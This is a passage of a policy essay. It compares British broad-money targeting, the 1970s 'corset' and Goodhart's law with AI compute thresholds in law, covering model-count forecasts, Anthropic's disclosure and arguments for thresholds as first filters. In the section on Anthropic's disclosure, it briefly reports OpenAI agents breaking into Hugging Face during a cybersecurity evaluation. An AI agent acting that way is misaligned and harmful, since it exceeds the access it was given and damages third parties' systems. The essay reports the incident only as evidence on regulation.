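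The banks had been paying high interest on large deposits to finance their lending. Deposit rates moved daily, whereas overdraft rates followed an official rate that changed more slowly. A company that borrowed £1 million at 11 per cent and deposited it at 12 per cent would make £10,000 a year. This "round-tripping" would add £1 million to M3, although the company had bought nothing. During 1973 M3 grew by 28 per cent, but M1, which left out most of these deposits, grew by only about 5 per cent.

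Policy was also too loose. Prime Minister Edward Heath resisted higher interest rates, and Goodhart accepts that the boom, especially in property, became excessive. The growth of M3 in these years therefore combined a real surge in spending power with deposits that had little bearing on spending, and the equations could not separate the two. By 1974 Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* was re-examining the Bank's earlier conclusion that the equations were a useful guide to policy.

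### The corset

Late in 1973 the government told the Bank to slow money growth without raising interest rates further. Goodhart set out the options, and he and John Fforde, the director responsible, preferred to limit the growth of interest-bearing deposits because banks had been bidding for them. The scheme became known as the corset. The authorities imposed it for 14 months from December 1973, about nine months from November 1976, and two years from June 1978.

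Each bank received an allowance for the growth of its interest-bearing deposits (Bank of England, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, 1982). A bank that exceeded its allowance had to place money with the Bank of England at no interest. From November 1974, the bank had to deposit 5 per cent of any excess up to 3 per cent over the allowance, 25 per cent of the excess between 3 and 5 per cent over, and 50 per cent of the rest.

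Suppose a bank was allowed £1,000 million and had £1,060 million. It had to hand over £1.5 million for the first £30 million of excess, £5 million for the next £20 million and £5 million for the last £10 million, a total of £11.5 million. If it then took in another £100 at 15 per cent interest, it could lend only £50 and had to charge the borrower 30 per cent just to cover the interest.

Few banks paid penalties before late 1979, partly because they could do much the same business in another form. Suppose a manufacturer wanted to borrow £1 million and a pension fund had £1 million to place with a bank. The bank could guarantee a short-term bill for the manufacturer to sell to the fund, instead of taking the deposit and making the loan. The manufacturer got its money, and the fund got a claim that was backed by the same bank and easy to sell. But since the bank had neither lent nor borrowed,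 nothing counted towards its allowance or £M3.

Market analysts called these bills the "bill leak". It grew from £350 million to £500 million during the first corset. After the second it shrank to £150 million, and during the third it reached nearly £2,700 million. The end of exchange controls in October 1979 opened another way around the corset, because customers could now hold sterling deposits at banks abroad. The Bank asked British banks not to use it, but could not restrain foreign ones.

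Banks also prepared for the corset while it was not in force. A bank's allowance depended on its deposits in a base period, so banks had an incentive to enter that period with as many as possible. Between July 1977 and June 1978, the deposits that the corset would cover grew by 21 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for £M3. The Bank responded by choosing a base period that began before it announced the third corset.

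When the third corset ended in June 1980, business returned to the banks. Goodhart and his colleagues had forecast that £M3 would rise by a little over 2 per cent in the first month, but it rose by nearly 5 per cent. Private deposits rose by £3 billion that month while the bill leak shrank by £1 billion, so returning bills could explain only about a third of the increase. Some of the rest probably came back from abroad, though later figures gave only slight evidence of this. The Bank of England most needed to distinguish returning business from new monetary growth, but had considerable difficulty doing so.

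### Targets and results, 1976 to 1987

Britain adopted published money targets during the sterling crisis of 1976, only a few years after the equation for broad money had failed. The equation for M1 had held up better, but officials had other reasons to prefer a broad aggregate. As Goodhart and Needham (2018), in *Historical reasons for the focus on broad monetary aggregates*, explain, British banks had long let customers make payments from time deposits, which blurred the boundary of M1. Broad money was also easy to relate to the government's finances. Roughly,

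growth in £M3 = government borrowing − government debt sold to the public + bank lending to the private sector + net inflows from abroad

A limit on broad money growth put pressure on the government to borrow less. Kit McMahon, a Bank of England director, wrote in 1975 that a published target would put "a tighter rope round the Chancellor's neck".

The Conservative government elected in 1979 gave the targets far more weight. Its Medium-Term Financial Strategy of March 1980 set falling target ranges for £M3 growth over four years, in the hope that employers and unions would expect lower inflation and settle for smaller pay rises. Goodhart had seen a similar proposal from two economists a few months earlier, and in a draft reply he called its method of choosing numbers "breath-taking in its irresponsibility". The Governor warned the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, that setting a four-year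 target was much harder than setting a one-year target.

| Period | Target for growth in £M3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 1979 to April 1980 | 7–11% | 9.6% (12.5% over the full financial year) |
| February 1980 to April 1981 | 7–11% | 19.1% |
| 1981–82 | 6–10% | Above the range |
| 1982–83 | 8–12%, raised from 5–9% | Within the range |
| 1983–84 | 7–11% | Within the range |
| 1984–85 | 6–10% | Above the range |
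| 1985–86 | 5–9% | Above the range |
| 1986–87 | 11–15% | Growing at 18% a year in October 1986 |

*The long road to 1981*, a history of the targets, gives the figures for the first two periods. The first success depended on the starting date, because the government left out two months of fast growth before its first Budget. The government met the 1982–83 target only after the Chancellor had raised the range.

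The overshoot of £M3 in 1980–81 suggested that policy was far too loose, but most other evidence suggested that it was too tight. Interest rates had reached 17 per cent in November 1979, the pound was very strong, and manufacturing output fell by 15 per cent in the recession. In January 1981 the Swiss economist Jürg Niehans reported to officials that the narrow aggregate M0 had been shrinking in real terms since mid-1979, and concluded that policy was too tight. By then the government had cut interest rates to 14 per cent, although £M3 was well above its target range. Keeping to the target would have meant raising rates during the recession.

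For the next few years officials watched £M3 alongside other indicators. The Bank of England's *Problems of monetary policy and change in the City*, a 1985 speech, set out the principle that the faster broad money grew, the more reassurance officials needed from the other indicators. That October the government decided not to force £M3 back into its target range. According to Hansard, it told Parliament that other indicators did not justify the tighter policy this would require.

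On 22 October 1986 the Governor of the Bank of England, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, reviewed Britain's broad money targets in a lecture at Loughborough, which the Bank published as *Financial change and broad money*. He acknowledged that the authorities had met only two of their last six annual targets for £M3. Yet inflation had fallen from a peak of more than 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. He argued that a simple public rule was useful only while the relationship between money and spending stayed predictable. If officials had to keep adjusting or overriding the rule, it would damage confidence. He suggested that it might be time to stop targeting broad money, but thought it would be unwise to ignore it.

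In the March 1987 Budget, the Chancellor, Nigel Lawson, set a range of 2 to 6 per cent for M0 growth. He cited the Governor's lecture and set no target for broad money (Hansard 1987).

### How money can outrun its target while inflation falls

*Getting the Measure of Money* (Evans, 2018) uses the growth-rate version of MV = PY throughout, in which the growth of money plus the growth of velocity equals inflation plus the growth of output. Suppose money grows by 13 per cent every year and output by 3 per cent, while velocity falls a little faster each year.

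| Year | Target for money | Money growth | Change in velocity | Growth in spending | Output growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–10% | 13% | −2% | 11% | 3% | 8% |
| 2 | 5–9% | 13% | −4% | 9% | 3% | 6% |
| 3 | 4–8% | 13% | −6% | 7% | 3% | 4% |

Money growth exceeds its target by more each year, while inflation halves. (Adding growth rates is an approximation, and exact multiplication gives inflation about half a point to a point lower.) If the government had held money growth to 6 per cent in the third year, with velocity still falling by 6 per cent, spending would not have grown, and either prices or output would have had to fall.

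Britain's figures followed roughly this pattern. A Treasury minister told Parliament that £M3 rose by 123 per cent from May 1979 to March 1986 (Hansard (1986)), which is about 12.5 per cent a year. The Governor said that the velocity of broad money had fallen by an average of 4 per cent a year since 1980, and that the velocity of £M3 was falling at an increasing rate.

This arithmetic does not explain why velocity fell. The cause also matters for compute thresholds, although no source draws the comparison. If broad money became misleading because officials tried to control it, a compute threshold might become misleading because developers adapt to the law. If the cause was innovation that would have happened anyway, a threshold could lose its meaning even if no developer changed its behavior in response.

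### Goodhart's law and the case that control was to blame

Goodhart stated his law at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He later called this a jocular footnote and found it odd that his public reputation rested on it. The paper, which he reprinted as Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, dealt with the "troublesome and at times unhappy" experience since 1971.

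Demand-for-money equations failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. According to Goodhart, the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the aggregate that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

The law is most convincing where the authorities restrict the measured quantity itself. The people they restrict then have a reason to find a substitute that the measure leaves out, and the total stops tracking what it used to track. The corset fits this closely, because banks and their customers replaced deposits with bills that served the same purpose. The bill leak grew each time the corset was on and shrank when it was off, which is hard to explain by a slow change in habits. The Bank of England itself doubted that the authorities could directly restrict any definition of money without close substitutes appearing.

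The law fits the failure of 1971 to 1973 less well, because the banks were not trying to get round a money target and the public did not know there was one. Goodhart himself attributes much of the failure to the reform, which encouraged banks to offer much better interest on deposits. He and Crockett had estimated their equation from years when the cartel and ceilings were in force, and the Bank then used it to justify abolishing both. Economists now explain this kind of mistake with the Lucas critique, which holds that behaviour under one set of rules may be a poor guide to behaviour under another.

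Velocity also fell throughout the 1980s, after the corset had gone, when banks no longer paid a penalty if their deposits grew and so had no reason to disguise them. West Germany's experience suggests that a target alone is not enough to destroy a statistical regularity. The country had used monetary targets since 1974, and in 1986 the Governor still described its relationship between money and incomes as "enviably predictable". He suggested that German banks, which had long offered every kind of service, had been sheltered from the rivalry that broke out in Britain when the boundaries between specialised lenders disappeared.

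### The case for innovation and deregulation

Economists who blame innovation start with the end of credit controls. Once banks could compete freely for mortgage business, households could borrow far more easily, and their debts rose from about 40 per cent of annual income in 1980 to almost 70 per cent in 1986. Many also held more savings. Suppose a family borrows an extra £5,000 against its house and leaves the money in an account as a reserve. Broad money rises by £5,000, but the family spends no more than before.

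Deposits also became a better investment. In 1980 accounts that paid no interest or needed only seven days' notice made up 71 per cent of deposits at the large London banks. By 1985 the share had fallen to 41 per cent because customers had moved to accounts with better rates. Interest rates were by then well above inflation, after a decade in which savers had often lost money in real terms. These changes gave people reasons to hold more money whether or not the government had a target for it, and competition between banks and building societies in particular did not depend on one.

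Taylor tested this explanation in *Financial innovation, inflation and the stability of the demand for broad money*. He estimated an equation for £M3 that included the interest rate on the new high-interest cheque accounts. The equation showed no sign of a break after the 1971 reform, and it predicted the 20 quarters from 1981 to 1985 well, which he had not used to estimate it. If he was right, the earlier equations had left out something that became important, and the regularity itself had not collapsed.

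However, an official in 1981 could hardly have used the equation that Taylor published in 1987, when everyone knew that these accounts had mattered. The Governor, who favoured much the same explanation, admitted that he could not separate money people held as savings from money they were about to spend. An explanation based on innovation that can fit any overshoot afterwards is little help in deciding whether to worry about the next one.

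The Governor's figures also show that households' bank deposits had grown no faster than their incomes since 1980. Industrial companies and non-bank financial institutions accounted for the whole fall in the velocity of £M3, in roughly equal parts. The financial institutions included building societies, which held growing bank balances. Household savings had grown quickly, but mostly in building societies, so they affected PSL2 rather than £M3.

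Control and innovation were also partly linked. In 1973 banks and building societies each held about £17 billion of personal savings. By 1980 the banks had £30 billion and the societies, which the corset did not cover, had £42 billion. In the 18 months after the corset ended, bank lending for house purchase rose from £2.5 billion to £4.7 billion. The Bank of England thought the corset might have contributed to both changes, though it listed other causes. Competition for savers would probably have come without the corset, but perhaps less suddenly.

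### The monetarist defence

Monetarists reject the premise that broad money had stopped working. The economist Tim Congdon bases his analysis on two principles: that national income is in equilibrium only when people want to hold the amount of money that exists, and that their demand for money is stable. If the stock of money grows faster than that demand, people try to get rid of the excess. One person can do so by buying something, but the seller then has the money. People keep spending the excess until prices and incomes have risen enough for them to want to hold the larger stock.

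On this view, broad money gave good warning of the booms of the early 1970s and late 1980s, and policymakers were wrong to stop heeding it. Pudner reports in *The critical role of "broad money"* that broad money grew by about 25 per cent a year from 1971 to 1973, before inflation reached nearly 25 per cent in 1975. It grew by about 15 per cent a year from 1986 to 1989, when house prices rose steeply and share prices nearly doubled. Inflation then peaked at 9.5 per cent in 1990. He argues that excess money goes first into shares and property, which would explain why consumer prices respond late.

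The second boom is the monetarists' best evidence from the period. Lawson dropped the broad money target in March 1987, when inflation was low and money was growing fast. Inflation roughly tripled within four years. Officials had explained away rapid monetary growth for most of the decade, so they were poorly placed to recognise when it mattered.

The early 1980s are difficult for monetarists to explain. £M3 grew by 19.1 per cent over the 1980–81 target period, faster than broad money grew in the later boom, yet inflation fell below 10 per cent by April 1982. Goodhart recalls that he and his colleagues waited anxiously for several years for the excess money to be spent in the shops, as they believed it had been after 1973, but this did not happen. Monetarists can reply that the demand for money rose enough to absorb the extra money in 1980 but not in 1987. That may be true, but it means that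 interpreting broad money growth requires an estimate of demand, which the Bank had been unable to make reliably.

A target also might not have prevented the boom. The last range for £M3, 11 to 15 per cent, would have allowed growth close to the rate that Pudner blames. A tighter range might have worked, but the government had missed most of the tighter ranges it set earlier. The case for watching broad money more carefully after 1987 is stronger than the case for keeping the target.

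### The money surge of 2020 and 2021

The dispute revived with the pandemic. During 2020 and 2021 the Bank of England bought £440 billion of government bonds with newly created money, a policy known as quantitative easing. The purchases equalled 18 per cent of M4ex, according to the slides for the Bank's *Workshop on Analysing the Information Content of Money* (2026). In earlier rounds each £1 billion of purchases had added only about £0.6 billion to broad money because other changes at the banks had partly offset them, but this time there was no overall offset. Broad money growth peaked at 15.4 per cent in the year to February 2021, according to Pudner. Inflation peaked at 11.1 per cent in October 2022, about 20 months later.

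Monetarists regard this as the result they predicted, but the timing of spending fits their prediction less well. At the end of 2021 households held nearly 20 per cent more money than two years earlier, yet their total spending in pounds was no higher. Consumer prices were 5 per cent higher, so people were buying fewer goods. Spending accelerated only in 2022 and 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, and the amount of money was then no longer excessive relative to spending.

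Two Bank economists, Clements-Partridge and Thomas, therefore argue in *Money talks, broadly speaking* (2026) that money contributed to the inflation but was not its main cause. They attribute the initial rise in late 2021 to supply problems, and think that higher energy prices probably made households spend their extra money sooner. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the war, so the episode does not show how much inflation the extra money would have caused by itself, but anyone who had ignored that money would have missed a real risk.

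The Bank's economists were following the excess money at the time, but in public the Bank discussed it as accumulated savings that might raise the volume of spending, and said little about the risk to prices. Since 2024 its Monetary Policy Report has included a regular box on money. In 2025 the Bank used the box to raise the possibility that there would soon be too little money relative to spending.

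The longer record helps to explain why broad money can be a useful warning but a poor annual target. In British data since 1780, the Bank of England slides show a correlation between money and national spending of 0.86 over cycles of 32 to 64 years and 0.67 over cycles of 8 to 32 years. Over cycles of 4 to 8 years, which are closer to the span of the 1980 strategy, the correlation is only 0.35.

At the workshop in March 2026, the Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill, suggested that central banks had neglected money too much since the failures of the 1980s. Goodhart agreed. He argued that when a large excess of money appears, a central bank should find out where it came from and explain the risk to the public, even if it concludes that the risk is small. Clements-Partridge and Thomas propose using money in this way, as a "canary in the coalmine" that prompts further investigation. Because the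 Bank would not be targeting a figure for broad money, the measure would come under less of the pressure Goodhart warned about. The Bank would still have to estimate how much money people want to hold.

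## The opposing views of fixed compute thresholds

A central bank can tolerate an imprecise measure of broad money if it uses the measure only to decide when to investigate. Supporters of compute thresholds want to use training compute in much the same way, to quickly choose which models a regulator should examine. Critics think a threshold fixed in law will soon pick out the wrong models.

### The case against a fixed line

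In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, questioned compute thresholds when the first ones were new. She connected the idea to an old dispute in her field over whether bigger is always better. A compute threshold makes most sense if models become riskier at some particular amount of compute. Hooker asked whether any such point exists and argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing.

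The uncertainty would be a problem even if methods never improved. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an Institute for Law & AI article that supports thresholds, describes how a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add compute, while its success at a particular task can change abruptly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add, subtract or multiply until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations, a five-hundredth of the European threshold. Other abilities appeared at other points. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit to a model that gets nine digits out of ten right. Either way, GPT-3's arithmetic gives no reason to expect serious risk to begin at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

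In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, August 2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado also found no strong technical basis for these numbers. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 in 2023, no model on the market had reached it, so officials were defining a class of models that nobody had yet used.

Her main objection is that a fixed threshold covers too many harmless models and misses some risky ones. She calls the first error a "compliance tax", because developers of harmless models have to write risk frameworks and pay for audits. It also makes rules that were meant to be exceptional more routine. The second error leaves risky models outside rules that lawmakers wrote for them. One cause is better training methods, which need less compute. Developers can also use a model trained with a lot of compute to produce one that needs much less, for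 instance by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, and the training total doesn't include this. Two models with the same capabilities may therefore face different rules.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the amendments of March 2026 replaced that provision with California's wording.

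### How both errors can grow at once

Lowering a compute threshold normally catches more harmless models but misses fewer dangerous ones, and raising it does the reverse. But if the threshold stays fixed, both errors can grow, because budgets and methods change at different speeds in different companies.

The table follows three hypothetical developers over two years, with the threshold set at 10^26. It uses effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method, as a proxy for capability.

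| Developer | Year | Training compute | Efficiency (year 1 = 1) | Effective compute | Compared with leader | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1 | 2 × 10^26 | 1 | 2 × 10^26 | 100% | Yes |
| Follower | 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 15% | No |
| Thrifty lab | 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 20% | No |
| Leader | 3 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 | 2 × 10^27 | 100% | Yes |
| Follower | 3 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2 | 3 × 10^26 | 15% | Yes |
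| Thrifty lab | 3 | 8 × 10^25 | 25 | 2 × 10^27 | 100% | No |

In the first year, only the leader of the three labs is over the threshold. By the third year, the follower is no closer to the leader, but a larger budget has put it over the threshold too. The thrifty lab has caught up with the leader, mostly through better methods, but none of its models legally counts as a frontier model.

The lab that uses less compute escapes regulation only because developers differ in efficiency. If all three labs had improved their methods at the same rate, no model below the threshold could have matched one above it, and the law would at least have ranked the models correctly.

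Whether the law is wrong to catch the follower's new model depends on what lawmakers want to find. The model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the leader's year 1 model, so if that model was dangerous enough to examine, this one is too. Catching it is an error only if lawmakers want to find models near the current frontier, as under the European definition, or if people have since learned to cope with the older level of capability. A forecast that hundreds of models will cross a threshold therefore doesn't prove that most of them will be harmless. Missing the thrifty lab's model is an error on either view of what the law should find.

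### Which models cross the lines

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute developers have used, lists 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. The list runs to about mid-2025, and Epoch AI could not confidently rule out another 22 models. The 33 models come from about a dozen developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them, so a low threshold burdens fewer companies than the number of models suggests.

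Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, is estimated at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Opus 4 estimate speculative and thinks the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so Opus 4 may have been under the American threshold.

In spring 2025 two groups forecast how quickly these numbers would rise. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then distributes the year's other models below that maximum in the same proportions as in earlier years. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start with the world's total compute use for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They divide it between training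 and other uses, and then among models of different sizes.

| Date | Source | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kumar and Manning, count | about 30 | 2 |
| About mid-2025 | Epoch AI, count | 33 | 2 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, forecast | | 10 |
| Start of 2027 | Epoch AI, forecast | | about 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| End of 2028 | Kumar and Manning, forecast | 165 (90% range 103–306) | 81 (90% range 45–148) |
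| Start of 2030 | Epoch AI, forecast | | over 200 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |

The forecasts agree fairly well. If Epoch AI's count grew at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it would be a little over 100 at the start of 2029, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. But both groups extrapolated from the same database, Epoch AI's list of notable models, so the agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

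Both groups expect the number of models above a fixed threshold to rise faster each year, because far more models are well below the largest training run than close to it. A threshold near the frontier covers only the largest runs, but once the frontier is a hundred times higher, the same threshold also covers many ordinary models. Kumar and Manning calculated that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

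Regulators might have to deal with fewer or more models than these. Kumar and Manning point out that some developers will release their models only in other jurisdictions, such as China, and that video generators may not count as general-purpose. But a company that modifies someone else's model may acquire duties of its own. Epoch AI counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek's R1 and the V3 model it was built on count as one entry.

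Outsiders cannot easily check the forecasts, because the leading developers mostly keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 entries as high-precision and gives no number for eight. It estimated some of the others from test scores, by working out how much compute a model with those scores would normally need. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the European threshold, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

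A developer with unusually efficient methods gets high scores from little compute, so estimating compute from its models' scores will overstate how much it used. Outside lists that rely on such estimates are therefore most likely to wrongly show a threshold as covering the models it is most likely to miss.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute the company used to train its Claude models. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some of them considerably fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier. The post gives no figures for individual models.

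McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expected capabilities to improve faster as AI did more of the algorithm research, even if training runs did not grow much. He warned that a threshold of 10^26 used alone could miss strong models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported California's law. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

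The statement corrected some informed guesses. backslashN (2026) started a discussion of it on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, replied that he had put the initial training of the Opus 4 generation at about 3 × 10^26 operations, and he has now lowered several of his assumptions. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, so the low figure is not the result of leaving these out.

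"Most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov noted that Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. If they did, the American threshold covers Anthropic's strongest models but misses some that are only slightly weaker. A single model above the threshold would make Anthropic a frontier developer under the three state laws, but its models below the threshold would still not count as frontier models.

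The disclosure is also the best available evidence on the 2025 forecasts, though it is indirect. In a note that Willison quotes, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10^26 FLOP and that future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI estimates that the model used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a successor could use nearly three times as much compute and stay below 10^26. Epoch AI's median forecast assumed that training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, runs the size of Grok-3's in February 2025 would have grown to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year later.

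In late November 2026 David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, put the leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure and McCandlish's can both be right if some companies used ten times as much compute as Anthropic to reach a similar level. Neither man offered a count of models, but the two figures together suggest that training runs grew more slowly than the forecast assumed, which would favour the lower part of Epoch AI's range for the start of 2027.

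Sacks worried that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 would cover too many developers. He said it could impose costs on smaller ones and so give an advantage to laboratories with more money. Anthropic's version avoids some of this because its lower threshold would apply only to large developers. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of them, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. He has an interest in presenting Anthropic as efficient, but he also gave competitors information that the company would have preferred to keep private.

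McCandlish said the threshold had already failed in one case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. He said the American rules did not cover the incident because they relied on the 10^26 threshold. But he acknowledged that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures, so OpenAI or a regulator would need to confirm his claim.

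### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds concede much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe compute as a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They still think it is the best measure available for the limited role of "initial filter". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly treats a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

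In Heim and Koessler's scheme, a developer that expects to cross the compute threshold notifies the regulator, then tests the model and assesses its risks. The results determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator may require some safeguards in advance as a precaution, but it should let the developer drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary. The threshold is meant to let regulators see what is coming and to make companies spend enough on understanding their own models. Heim and Koessler would keep most AI rules independent of training compute.

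Their case for compute depends heavily on timing. Capability tests are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them until a model exists. The number of users would identify the most widely used models, but only after release. Training compute is the one measure a developer can estimate before the training run starts. The Hugging Face incident supports this part of the argument. The agents did the damage during an evaluation, so a rule that applied only after an evaluation had found something would have come too late.

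Compute also tracks cost, so universities, start-ups and individual researchers stay below a compute threshold without a special exemption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that the training used 3.6 × 10^25 operations. On those figures, a run of 10^25 operations cost very roughly $10 million in 2024. This protection weakens as better chips make the same number of operations cheaper.

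Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Regulators might lower it because algorithms have improved, or raise it because cheaper computing would otherwise bring more small companies within its scope. Another reason to raise it would be evidence that the models just above it pose little risk. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand that misuse.

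Heim and Koessler consider a compute threshold hard to evade because, with a given method, a developer can use less compute only by accepting a weaker model, which is likely to be less dangerous too. They regard gains in algorithmic efficiency as gradual technical progress rather than evasion. This distinction is reasonable for judging whether developers are cheating, but it is less helpful to a regulator, who misses the same model in either case.

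*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* answers part of that difficulty. A new capability usually appears first in an expensive model and becomes cheaper to build later. If regulators and developers study the expensive model carefully, they may have time to work out safety practices and defences before many others can build something similar. By this argument, a threshold that misses the cheaper imitations is still worth having if it catches the first model with each new capability. McCandlish's disclosure casts doubt on whether a threshold of 10^26 would catch those first models, because some models below it had advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10^25 may still catch them.

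Heim and Koessler also reply to Hooker directly. They accept that she raises real difficulties but say she pays too little attention to the useful properties of compute, the limited job that a threshold should do, and what the existing laws provide. An uncertain link between compute and risk would be a serious objection to a law that banned every model above 10^26, but it matters much less if crossing the threshold leads to a closer look.

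This was a good answer for the laws in force when Heim and Koessler wrote. European law can add a model that falls below the threshold or exempt one above it. The answer works less well for the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since then. Most of the duties in those laws involve transparency, as Heim and Koessler would want, but the laws have no way to add a capable model that falls below the threshold. Hooker's objection therefore has more force against them.

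One of Heim and Koessler's technical assumptions has aged badly. They recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, and at most about 14 per cent in the cases they knew. They recognised that fine-tuning could still improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Developers have since put far more effort into reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, used less than a tenth as much compute for reasoning training as GPT-4o used for its main run, and that reasoning compute then grew about tenfold every three to five months.

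The European and American laws include later training in the total, but this does not solve the problem. An operation spent on reasoning training may add much more capability than one in the main run, so the total becomes a worse guide to capability as the mix of the two changes. Epoch AI warned that a model trained with a fraction of the threshold compute could far exceed the capabilities that lawmakers had in mind. Heim and Koessler argued that compute was the most suitable measure "currently", and that regulators should add other measures if its link with capability weakened.

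### A trigger and a target

The first-filter argument suggests a reply to the comparison with British money, although no source makes that reply. Sterling M3 (£M3) was a target that officials were supposed to steer, whereas a compute threshold is a trigger that regulators use only to pick out the models that need attention. When one developer uses another 10^25 operations, regulators do not change anything for the rest of the industry.

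A mistake in a compute threshold does less damage than a mistake in a monetary target. Keeping to the £M3 target in the recession of 1980–81 would have hurt borrowers across the country. If a compute threshold wrongly covers a harmless model, its developer has to file reports and perhaps pay for tests. Under European law, the developer can ask for these duties to end.

A trigger is also less subject to Goodhart's law, because it mainly puts pressure on developers close to the threshold. A company planning to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations could avoid becoming a frontier developer by cutting its training run by about a tenth, but one planning to use 10^27 would have to cut its run by nine-tenths. That would make no sense just to save the cost of publishing a safety framework and some reports.

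But Britain's monetary policy included a trigger as well as a target. The trigger, known as the corset, penalised banks whose deposits exceeded an allowance, and banks avoided it by arranging the same loans through bills. Distillation could allow similar avoidance in AI if a developer trained a large model, kept it private and sold a small one with most of its abilities.

The corset gave banks a much stronger reason to do this, because every extra pound above the allowance added to the penalty. A developer above 10^26 has about the same duties whether it uses twice or ten times that amount. How much developers adapt should therefore depend on how heavy the duties are. Publication requirements give them little reason to redesign a model, but a licensing requirement or a long delay before release might give them a strong one.

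*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that developers at both ends of the industry will have reasons to use less compute. Large developers may do so to avoid scrutiny. Start-ups, universities and Chinese companies, which American export controls have cut off from the best chips, would need to do so even without thresholds, and they publish many of their methods for anyone to use.

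That second group resembles the banks and building societies of the 1980s, whose competition for savers changed the velocity of broad money even though they weren't trying to defeat a control. McCandlish's account of Claude is similar. Better algorithms save Anthropic money and time whether or not California has a threshold, but they have also kept capable models below it. Calling the threshold a trigger is a good reply to Goodhart's law but doesn't address innovation, because a filter that sorts models wrongly fails whatever the reason.

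A compute threshold's failures may also be harder to notice. When £M3 gave the wrong signal in 1980, officials could check it against output and the exchange rate. A regulator has no comparable figures for a model that falls below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model, but first it has to find out what the model can do. Under the three American laws, the model's developer does not have to file the transparency or incident reports that would alert the state. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that would reduce this dependence on the threshold by setting baseline standards for all AI companies.

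The possibility of unseen errors is a reason to set a first filter low. A doctor who screens patients for a serious disease accepts many false alarms, because a second test can clear a healthy patient, while a patient wrongly sent home may not return until it is too late. The same reasoning favours 10^25 over 10^26, but only if the second test is cheap and quick enough to run on the extra models. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028, the lower threshold would cover 165 models and the higher one 81. Regulators could probably read 84 more notifications, but 84 more full evaluations would be much harder to carry out. Without those evaluations, developers of harmless models would have no way to get them cleared.

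## Whether compute can be measured more reliably than money

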